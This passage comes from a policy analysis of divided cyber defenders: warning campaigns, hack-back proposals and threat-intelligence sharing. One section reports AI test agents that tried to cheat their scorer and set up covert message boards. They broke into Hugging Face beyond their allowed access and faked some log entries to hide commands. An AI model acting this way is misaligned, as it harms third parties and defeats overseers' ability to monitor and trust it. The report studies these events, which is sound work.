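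Compared with the control group, the 35,832 reports led to about 960 extra fixes, or one for every 37 reports. The main obstacle was getting anyone to read them. Recipients opened only 5.8% of the reports, though about 40% of the flaws in the opened reports were then fixed. For half of the WordPress sites in the standard-address group, every email bounced. The five hosting providers with the most affected sites, 2,082 in total, didn't open any reports. On the second day, another provider threatened to sue the researchers' university.

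Later experiments had much better results. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) looked up by hand the contact details for 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics with a setting that broke privacy law. Of the owners they notified, 56.6% fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% in the control group. The rate was 76.3% for letters from a university law group and 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that mentioned only privacy.

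The setting was easy to change and put owners at legal risk, so a difficult security patch would probably get a weaker response. But *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports fix rates of 45% to 52% for security problems on websites, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Many owners will evidently act if they get a message they trust. However, finding addresses by hand and posting letters takes far longer than an automated attack.

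Hosting providers are easier to find than individual owners, and they often have enough access to fix the problem. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies to learn why only 20% to 30% of warnings about websites usually lead to a fix. Most of the companies handled warnings routinely. They removed phishing pages and malware, but considered the flaws that let attackers in to be the customer's responsibility. Customers paid too little to cover the extra work, and the companies dealt with many compromised sites every day. This resembles the underinvestment in the economic models.

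Warnings through government services have had mixed results. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a flaw that let strangers alter the records that direct traffic to a website. In one of three campaigns, the researchers contacted 168 national emergency teams and showed them how their countries compared. By the end of the campaigns, owners had fixed about 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers that held the records. These figures include some fixes that owners would have made without the campaigns. About 2% of the teams replied that acting on the flaw was outside their mandate.

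Owners are more likely to act on a warning when ignoring it has consequences. *Am I Infected?* (2025) cites an experiment on household devices infected with Mirai, a program that uses them in attacks. Many customers cleaned up their devices when their internet provider quarantined them, but warnings by email alone had no observable effect. The paper also mentions a survey of 17 users with infected devices, only four of whom completed all the steps for removing the infection. Some owners who want to act on a warning still need somebody else to do the work.

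### Proposals to let others act

These results are the best argument for wider authority. If most owners neither find the flaw themselves nor respond to a warning, waiting for their permission leaves their machines vulnerable, and attackers may use them to attack others. The argument is strongest for products such as home routers, whose owners may not know that these devices need updates.

Most American proposals, however, would give companies more freedom to act against attackers. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims enter an attacker's systems to disrupt an attack or monitor the attacker. The full House never voted on it. The Cipher Brief complains that in forty years of legislating on computer security, Congress has never settled whether a victim may interrupt the transfer of its own data during a theft.

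In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. The bill would let the president license private hackers to disrupt foreign cyber operations, according to Lee's office (*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026). Supporters of a similar earlier bill argued that private hackers could move faster than overburdened agencies, according to heise's *Cyber pirates*.

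President Trump adopted a more controlled version on 12 August, in a memorandum creating a programme for companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems under contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. WUWM's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) reports that the government will choose the targets and vet the companies, and that each company must set aside $1 million in case it fails to meet its obligations. The departments had two months to resolve the open questions. One is whether the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement would cover a contractor. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* calls the companies' potential defence untested.

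Such a programme might reduce the number of attacks or slow them down. But it wouldn't give anybody permission to patch the hospital's server, so it does little about the obstacle that matters most to the fragmentation argument.

A government could address that obstacle more directly by extending the FBI's method to automatic patching. An agency would scan for a dangerous flaw, test the fix on each affected model and install it wherever the owner hadn't acted by a deadline. The router operation of April 2026 came close, since the FBI undid the hackers' changes and also blocked their way in. But the 2016 warrant rule applies to computers that somebody has already damaged. Patching machines before a break-in would probably require a new law or the owners' consent.

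### Errors, abuse and the speed of attacks

Misattribution is the main objection to hacking back, because an attack rarely comes from a machine the attacker owns. Gootloader's operators used WordPress sites that belonged to other victims. A company that traced an infection to one of those sites and destroyed the server would have harmed a small business and left the criminals free to use another site. Stener lists attribution among the reasons Congress rejected the 2017 and 2019 bills, along with legal immunity and the effect on foreign policy.

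Even an action against the right group can damage other people's systems. Chris Wysopal, a veteran security executive, warned that a company could take down a hospital's servers or a transport firm by mistake, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026). If a hospital had to cancel operations for a week, a $1 million deposit would cover little of the loss. The column also quotes Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, who says that companies acting abroad would almost certainly break local laws.

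Automatic government patching doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, but an agency that can send commands to millions of private machines could also use that power for surveillance, and a hacker who broke into the agency could use it for anything. Buterin has a similar worry about an enemy capturing a central defender. Court approval limits what the government may do with the system, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the agency's credentials.

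Faster attacks make the present procedure less useful. In the Exchange case, other hacking groups began exploiting the flaws in early March, soon after Microsoft announced them, and the FBI did not act until 13 April. If AI agents can find vulnerable machines and steal from them within hours, a warrant that takes weeks to prepare can only help with cleanup. AI could shorten the time needed to find the machines and test a command, but a judge would still have to approve the operation. To keep up, courts or legislators would have to approve some actions in advance.

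Advance approval makes sense for actions that are narrow, easy to reverse and identical on every machine, such as restoring a router's settings. It would be much riskier for a factory's control system, where a restart can stop production. Acting quickly also leaves less time to catch mistakes, and a bad command sent to 100,000 machines could disable all of them. Sending each command to 1% of the machines first and waiting an hour would limit most such mistakes to 1,000 machines. The delay would also give the attacker another hour, which is worth accepting unless the whole attack takes minutes.

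The argument from speed is weaker for hacking back. A faster attacker is no easier to identify, and a company that strikes back within minutes has less time to check whose server it is attacking.

Owners could avoid much of the legal problem by giving consent before an emergency. A water utility could authorise a government agency or a neighbouring utility to isolate certain computers if specified warning signs appeared, and could set up the accounts and test the procedure beforehand. This would not require changing the law on unauthorised access. But the utility would have to know which computers it has and which of them it can safely cut off, and the owners who most need outside help are probably the least likely to know this.

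## What the AI-agent intrusions of 2026 showed about divided defenders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and actions, while Hugging Face had its own server logs. The companies didn't realise that their records described the same incident until 20 July, nine days after the agents got in.

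### Who could see what

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal package server. OpenAI's technical report says they began leaving notes for each other on this server in May, and that in late June some of them gained administrator control of it.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff then found the administrator-level compromise, blocked the routes the agents had used, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. By 8 July, the agents had a new board and a new way onto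 the internet.

| Date | Event | What OpenAI had | What Hugging Face had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents control the package server | An alert, traced to the test | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates the crashed server | Evidence of a serious compromise | Nothing |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet and find leaked Hugging Face credentials | The agents' messages and actions | At most, some odd use of customer accounts |
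| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face | The same kind of records, but no reported alert | Security alerts, then knowledge of the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public disclosure | A log of the attack, but no culprit |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A new alert, with no known link to Hugging Face | Nothing new |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials | Both halves | Both halves |

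Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorting through the company's telemetry connected several warning signs and flagged the compromise. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT firm noze, puts the agents' last recorded action on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. It summarises *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Hugging Face published two weeks after the attack. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Some accounts say the attack lasted four and a half days, which includes the agents' preparations elsewhere.

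Hugging Face could have caught the attack sooner. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of it, but the alerts didn't get a high enough priority, so nobody put them together in time. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. Its co-founder Clément Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave.)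 The two companies were therefore in contact while each held part of the information needed to identify the model, but they didn't compare it because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to compare.

Two days later, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about agents in its own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account the agents had used for storage.

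Eight of the nine days passed before OpenAI's alert on 19 July, and matching the two halves took about a day once OpenAI had investigated its own agents. The delay came more from OpenAI's poor use of its own telemetry than from the division between the two owners, which is a problem for the fragmentation argument. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's logs to discover that its agents were attacking another company, because it had the agents' own messages and had seen the first board in June. OpenAI also says that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it later checked, but OpenAI wasn't running it during these tests.

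Divided control limited what each company could stop. Hugging Face could fix its security flaws, cancel credentials and cut connections, but it couldn't switch off the agents. OpenAI, which could have switched them off at any time, couldn't repair Hugging Face's servers. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for most of another week.

### How the agents worked together

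OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

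More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours, often while looking for a way around a task that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI reports that ExploitGym has 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to deceive or tamper with it. A single method of doing so would have worked for all of them.

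One agent became an organiser and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had done work that traced back to the organiser. The agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage the work. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would be useful to the group.

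A discovery by one agent quickly became available to the rest. On 10 July, an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use. Later agents also reused a credential that another agent had taken from Hugging Face's servers and a technique that another had worked out. In the fragmentation argument's terms, the agents' transferable share was high. They had the same aim, used the same server, and had no customers to protect or lawyers to consult. Hugging Face and OpenAI had customers and lawyers to consider, which gave them reason to be careful about what they shared, though there is no evidence that caution caused the delay.

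The agents' teamwork also had drawbacks. The organiser complained about "too many duplicate efforts", a problem that groups of human defenders may also have. The board was another weakness, since it ran on a server that one company controlled. Anyone at OpenAI who read it on 11 July would have seen most of the plan, because about 60% of the messages by that afternoon concerned Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled the 311 storage areas that the agents had used to communicate. An attacker who coordinates many agents has to give them some way to communicate, and a defender who finds it may learn about all of them at once.

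It is less certain how far the agents' records can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale faked entries, in which an agent hid the command it really ran. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The researchers didn't try to verify OpenAI's own report. They spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call unreliable.

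### When rented models refuse to help

Hugging Face's log of the attack had more than 17,000 entries, too many to read by hand. The company gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic. A victim that relied on the simple scan could have left many stolen credentials working.

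Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune (2026) also identifies them as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

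The optimists' tally of compute doesn't account for whether defenders are allowed to use it. Hugging Face could pay for as much access to the best models as it needed, but it couldn't use them for the job it most needed done that week. A defender who rents a model therefore needs the provider's permission as well as the victim's. The attacking agents weren't restricted in this way, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals for the test, and a criminal running a downloaded model on rented chips wouldn't be either.

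Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. If a provider let through everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. A better solution is to identify defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), but only after the attack was over. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing a hosted model on real malicious files before an emergency, and having a downloadable model ready in case the hosted one refuses.

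Having a model ready also lets a victim avoid sending sensitive data to an outside provider. Hugging Face's log contained live credentials, and none of them left the company because it analysed the log in-house. Even if a provider never refuses requests, victims must send it their telemetry to use its compute, and some will reasonably hesitate to do so.

Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run its own model, but many owners don't. In the comments on the company's disclosure, one reader asked what a smaller victim should do. Another replied that four Sparks, small computers built for AI work, could run GLM-5.2 well enough without costing a fortune. Neither offered a test of that claim, and a school would still need someone who knew what to ask the model. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI credits to investigate an attack that had ended weeks before, covering around 1,300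 very long transcripts and running some experiments. OpenAI gave them both the credits and the records, a rare case of one owner providing compute and telemetry to outsiders.

The evidence on refusals comes from one company's account of one incident, which doesn't include the number of requests the providers blocked. It shows that refusals can delay an investigation, but not how often they do.

### How long other owners waited

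The intrusions also involved owners other than Hugging Face and OpenAI. The agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base, as Shivam describes in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. Modal's own systems were unharmed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that the agents also used leaked credentials for four accounts on four other services, two of which allowed only reading. One of these may be the account at "Organization 1" in OpenAI's report, where the agents stored stolen data and tools.

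The delay before an affected party hears from the attacker's operator is the time the operator takes to discover what happened plus the time it then takes to tell that party.

| Affected party | First known event | Operator's discovery | Notice from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, which makes the package server's software | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
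| Account holder at Organization 1 | By 9 July | 19–20 July | Missing |
| Modal's customer | 9 July | Missing | Missing |
| Australian Medicare portal | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's case | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Three companies entered by Google's Gemini | Missing | Missing | Missing |

"Missing" marks a gap in the table and isn't evidence that nobody gave notice. The last three rows are separate cases from 2026, and without their dates we can't tell whether nine days is typical. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular were unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

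In the two rows with complete dates, OpenAI took nine days to discover the problem and then told the other company within about a day. If the alert of 27 June counts as the discovery in the JFrog case, discovery was much faster and notification much slower. Warning JFrog also had a wider benefit, because its engineers could fix the flaws for every company that uses the software. The warning to Hugging Face helped only that company, which by then had been rid of the agents for a week.

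A threat-intelligence firm with no part in the attack held some of the evidence. During the attack, its monitoring system found material that the agents had stored in two public repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Dead drops in public*, the firm's article in SC Media, the system catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510. The files included the agents' tools and stolen data, and were uploaded in less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July. The firm had only a small part of the material, and having the files did not mean it understood them. But on the weekend of the attack at least three companies held pieces of the evidence, and the one under attack had the least information about who was responsible.

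### How much a single defender achieved

Hugging Face ended the break-in without OpenAI's help, which is the best evidence against the fragmentation argument. About 700 agents had attacked it, and the company used its own staff and machines to detect them, remove them and rebuild the affected servers. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with the tests. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a similar account of the damage. On this evidence, an owner doesn't always need the majority's compute.

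The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face cut the agents off. According to noze, investigators recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July, 3,892 from the 12th and 1,130 from the 13th, a partial day. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had stopped early on the 12th because their test runs had ended, and they don't know why so many ended together. The remaining agents found new ways in when defenders closed the old ones. It is unknown whether Hugging Face would have defended itself as well if all 700 agents had kept going.

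The agents also had a limited aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was mapping what it could do, fairly cautiously. The agents went from running their first code on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several parts of its network in less than 13 hours, on a weekend. Containment after two days was soon enough in this case, but it would have been too late against many other attackers, since one who wanted to destroy data would have had more than a day to do it.

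The case counts against the first premise of the optimists' argument, that most compute is on the defenders' side. OpenAI's compute belongs on that side by any reasonable count, but in July part of it was running the attack. Bengio's doubt that an owner's good intentions guarantee its AI's good behavior proved justified, at least for a model being tested with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI also cooperated about as fully as an attacker's operator could. It told Hugging Face the same day it found the link, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved. Schneier thinks that if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Such a company might have denied everything, and a criminal group would have kept its agents running. A criminal group's agents would probably also have been harder to spot, since OpenAI found that its own had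 tried to fool the automatic scorer but had made little effort to hide from people.

A victim of a hostile operator can't expect the operator to call and share its half of the record. The victim would have to piece the attack together with help from the companies whose services the agents had passed through. In July, those included a cloud customer that had left a program open and a firm that had copied the agents' files without being asked.

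## Sharing telemetry and threat intelligence

Owners who can't act inside each other's systems can still share what an attack looks like. If one victim's evidence reached the other owners before the attacker did, most attacks would work only once, and the division among defenders would matter much less. The benefit depends on how quickly the evidence arrives and how much of it is still useful by then.

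### From a victim's log to another owner's block rule

Suppose a clinic's logs show that at 3:12 one morning, its backup account started a program from a temporary folder. The program read the stored passwords and sent 40 megabytes to an unfamiliar address, 203.0.113.7. This record is telemetry. An analyst could take two indicators of compromise from it, the address and the program's file fingerprint. The analyst could also describe the attacker's behaviour: a backup account runs a program from a temporary folder, reads passwords and uploads data. Security staff call such descriptions *tactics, techniques and procedures*.

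The telemetry is the most informative, but it may include patients' names and reveal the layout of the clinic's network. A computer can search for an indicator instantly, but the attacker can evade the search by renting a new address or altering one byte of the program. The attacker's behaviour is harder to change, though other owners can look for it only if they keep similar logs and have somebody who can write a rule to search them.

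Before another owner can block the address, the clinic has to notice the event and work out that it was an attack. Its lawyers check whether privacy law, a contract or the risk of a lawsuit prevents disclosure. Staff then remove private details and put the indicators into a standard format, usually STIX, with a label limiting how far recipients may share them. An ISAC or a security company distributes them. The recipient's software imports them and compares them with the recipient's network traffic, and a person or an automatic rule determines what to block.

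With some invented but plausible times, the process might look like this:

| Stage | Hours | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and investigation | 24 | Anything the clinic didn't log |
| Legal review | 24 | Details that suggest negligence |
| Removing private data | 6 | Which accounts and machines the attacker used |
| Formatting | 4 | The order of events |
| Distribution and import | 2 | How confident the analyst was |
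| Recipient's decision | 12 | The explanation, if nobody reads it |

The whole process takes 72 hours, and by the end a detailed story has become an address on a list.

Most shared data seems to consist of bare indicators. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million STIX records from public sources. More than 90% were malware signatures or web addresses, and only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack. About 19% of the entries on attackers contained incorrect information.

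The missing context creates work for the recipient. In *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), a manager at a managed security provider said his staff may phone a client at 2 a.m. about a critical alert, only to learn it is a false alarm. The staff then have to explain why the alert went off, and he valued written reports over indicators because the reports help them explain it.

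### Who exchanges information, and at what price

ISACs date from a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged each critical industry in the United States to set one up. Typically, a member reports what it has seen, and the centre's analysts remove the member's name, compare the report with others and alert the other members. Private-sector members usually pay dues based on their size.

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a nonprofit through which competing security companies exchange findings. Members have to contribute to stay in, and a scoring system gives more credit for indicators that come with context. One member, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand indicators a week, according to *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026). In return, it receives other members' indicators and some of their research before publication. Brown, who works for Trinity Cyber, says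 an indicator is mainly a lead and becomes valuable when another team connects it to something in its own traffic. Because the members sell security products, a finding can protect customers who have never heard of the alliance.

Other companies sell intelligence directly. Bouwman and colleagues found that leading vendors charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year, though one customer had negotiated a price down by a factor of ten. The contracts forbid customers to pass the data on. Vendors also vet their customers so that attackers can't subscribe to learn which of their servers have been detected. This secrecy keeps the information useful for longer, but it also keeps warnings from owners who haven't paid.

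MS-ISAC, the centre for US state and local governments, was once free for its members. More than 18,500 public bodies used it, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, withdrew $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September. The nonprofit that runs the centre kept the services going and began charging for membership. The centre's Carlos Kizzee said the services would cost about $1 million a month. By November 2026, sixteen states had bought memberships that cover every level of government in the state.

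On those figures, the old budget of roughly $20 million came to about $1,100 a year for each public body. The price of the cheapest high-end commercial subscription would have covered about 90 of these bodies. MS-ISAC also offers services such as blocking connections to harmful web domains. These suit small towns particularly well because the centre acts on warnings itself, so a town doesn't need an analyst to import the indicator and decide what to do about it.

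Federal grants might cover the new fees, but the rules are confusing. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says that state and local governments can spend a federal cybersecurity grant on membership. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reported in July that FEMA, which administers the grants, prohibits using them for membership fees that bundle in technical services, because it can't tell whether the price is reasonable. Governments may use the grants to buy individual services instead.

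Senator Mark Warner proposed in June to restore free access to MS-ISAC with $50 million a year. His bill would also require CISA to try to win back the organisations that left when the funding ended, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. Warner says many small and rural communities lost affordable help. These are mostly trailing-edge organisations, which were the least able to replace the cheapest form of sharing in the United States when it was cut back.

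### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) removes several legal risks for companies that voluntarily share threat information, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains. Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, and companies can't be held liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes. Shared information keeps its legal privilege and trade-secret protection, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

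The law expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it lapsed again for a few days. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says the next renewal, which President Trump signed on 3 February, applied retroactively. A stopgap funding bill then extended the law from the end of September to 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address his free-speech concerns, has been the main obstacle to permanent renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

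In early December 2026 the law was still in force but due to expire within days. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Congress was also negotiating another stopgap budget to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. That budget would extend the sharing law only if Congress again included an extension in it.

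The effect of a lapse in the law is unclear. Industry associations wrote in July that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the law's protections. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Perhaps the protections matter less than their supporters claim, or perhaps companies kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore them. If the second explanation is right, companies may become more cautious with each lapse.

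Some companies withhold information even when the law protects them. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, said in September 2026 that businesses still share too little, partly because some wrongly believe the FBI will pass their information to regulators. Gate 15's *Weekly Security Sprint EP 173. Information Sharing, Strategies, and AI* (2026) summarises his remarks and the FBI's new strategy, which aims to notify potential victims within hours instead of days, and eventually within minutes.

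The European Union relies more on mandatory reporting. Its NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors to warn their national authority or emergency team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A fuller report, with any indicators of compromise they have, is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month. The authority or team should reply to the first warning within 24 hours if possible, with advice if the victim asks for it. Reporting an incident doesn't by itself increase the victim's liability.

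NIS2 leaves sharing information between companies voluntary, as in the United States. Governments have to make it possible, and companies have to tell the authorities when they join a sharing arrangement. The mandatory reports give national teams information that no American exchange gets from volunteers. But most small organisations don't have to report, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law. A company that takes the full 24 hours to warn its authority would also be too late for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

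### What the feeds contain

The most detailed measurements are in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, for which Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malware fingerprints every hour. Most of their analysis covers December 2017 to July 2018. They sorted the address feeds into six categories by what the addresses had supposedly done, such as sending spam or guessing passwords, and compared feeds within each category.

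In the scanning category, 73% of the addresses appeared in only one feed, as did 88% in the password-guessing category and over 97% in the other four. The lists would have been similar if the feeds had each seen most of the malicious addresses. An owner who subscribes to a single feed therefore misses nearly everything the others report.

Accuracy is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses. Li and colleagues instead compiled addresses that a feed should almost never contain, such as those of popular websites and of shared delivery networks serving thousands of sites. Twenty-one feeds included addresses of popular sites. One commercial malware feed listed 3,489 delivery-network addresses, about 1.6% of the entries it added during the study. Even at that rate, an owner who automatically blocked everything in the feed could have lost access to many legitimate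 websites.

Bouwman and colleagues tested whether expensive intelligence is better. One of them interned at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, which gave the researchers access to over 420,000 indicators from 2013 to 2018. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups came from both vendors, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor listed it more than a month after the first on average, although this result is based on only 44 indicators.

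The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much the vendors miss. In the second half of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If the two found indicators independently from the same pool, the second vendor saw about 13% of the pool and the first about 1.3%, or roughly 14% together. But the vendors probably watch different customers and regions, which would reduce the overlap and make this estimate of their coverage too low. Even if their coverage is several times higher, the two subscriptions together would still miss a large share of the pool.

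These results suggest that each defender sees a small and different part of the attacks, which supports the fragmentation argument. But they also mean that sharing could help a lot, because each defender's data would include attacks that others had missed.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 people who use paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds because these waste less of their analysts' time, and few of them worried about missed threats. One interviewee at an oil and gas company said companies in the sector often warned each other before the paid vendors did.

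Sharing communities can also find threats that established services miss, at least on a new topic. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who collected malicious web domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection services had already identified 58.4% of the domains on the coalition's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. However, the coalition kept its error rate low by requiring confirmation from existing security tools, which excluded many of the volunteers' own discoveries. Domains related to COVID-19 made up less than 4% of the final blocklist.

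Official audits of government sharing have been discouraging. CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which computers exchange threat indicators without human help. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2020 that the information was too poor in quality to reduce threats effectively, partly because few participants contributed. In 2024 the inspector general found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop evidently came from one important federal contributor's decision to stop taking part.

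### Whether sharing prevents breaches

None of these studies shows that organisations that share information suffer fewer breaches. They measure how many indicators people share, how fast and how accurately. But an indicator prevents a breach only if the attacker reuses it against an owner who has received it and acts on it. Some individual cases are encouraging. Wiley Rein credits the 2015 law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American telephone companies, and says the investigators passed what they learned to 80 other countries. But nobody knows how the response would have gone without the law.

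The end of free MS-ISAC membership offers a way to test whether membership improves security. Researchers could compare towns in the sixteen states that bought statewide memberships with similar towns elsewhere, before and after the change. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because organisations that join an ISAC probably take security more seriously anyway. Researchers would also need to count something outsiders can see, such as days when public services were down, since towns that lost the centre's monitoring might report fewer breaches only because they noticed fewer.

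### Why companies keep information to themselves

Suppose ten banks each discover one useful indicator a month. Preparing it for release costs a bank 5 in staff time, and sharing it saves each of the other nine banks 1 (the numbers are invented). If every bank shares, each receives 9 and spends 5, for a net gain of 4. But a bank that withholds its indicator while the others share gains 9. Whatever the others do, each bank does better by withholding, so if each decides alone, none will share and none will gain anything.

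Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled this problem in 2003 and found that sharing lets firms reach the same level of security for less money, but that without a further incentive each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending. The Cyber Threat Alliance's contribution rule provides such an incentive. If a bank receives nothing unless it contributes, it gains 4 by contributing and 0 by not contributing.

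The 2015 law addresses a separate obstacle, the legal risk of sharing. Suppose each disclosure also carries an expected cost of 6 from lawsuits and bad publicity. Sharing then costs 11 and produces benefits of 9, so even a rule requiring every bank to share would make them worse off. Legal protection can make sharing worthwhile for the group by removing the lawsuits, but it doesn't give any single bank a reason to share, because withholding still saves that bank 5.

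If an exchange counts only the volume of contributions, members can meet their quota with junk, which is presumably why the alliance's scoring rewards context. Contribution rules also exclude organisations that have nothing to offer. A school without a security analyst can't find several thousand indicators a week, although letting the school read theirs would take the other members almost no effort. MS-ISAC solved this with public funding, which let it treat the information as a public good, though every extra reader makes it more likely that an attacker is reading too.

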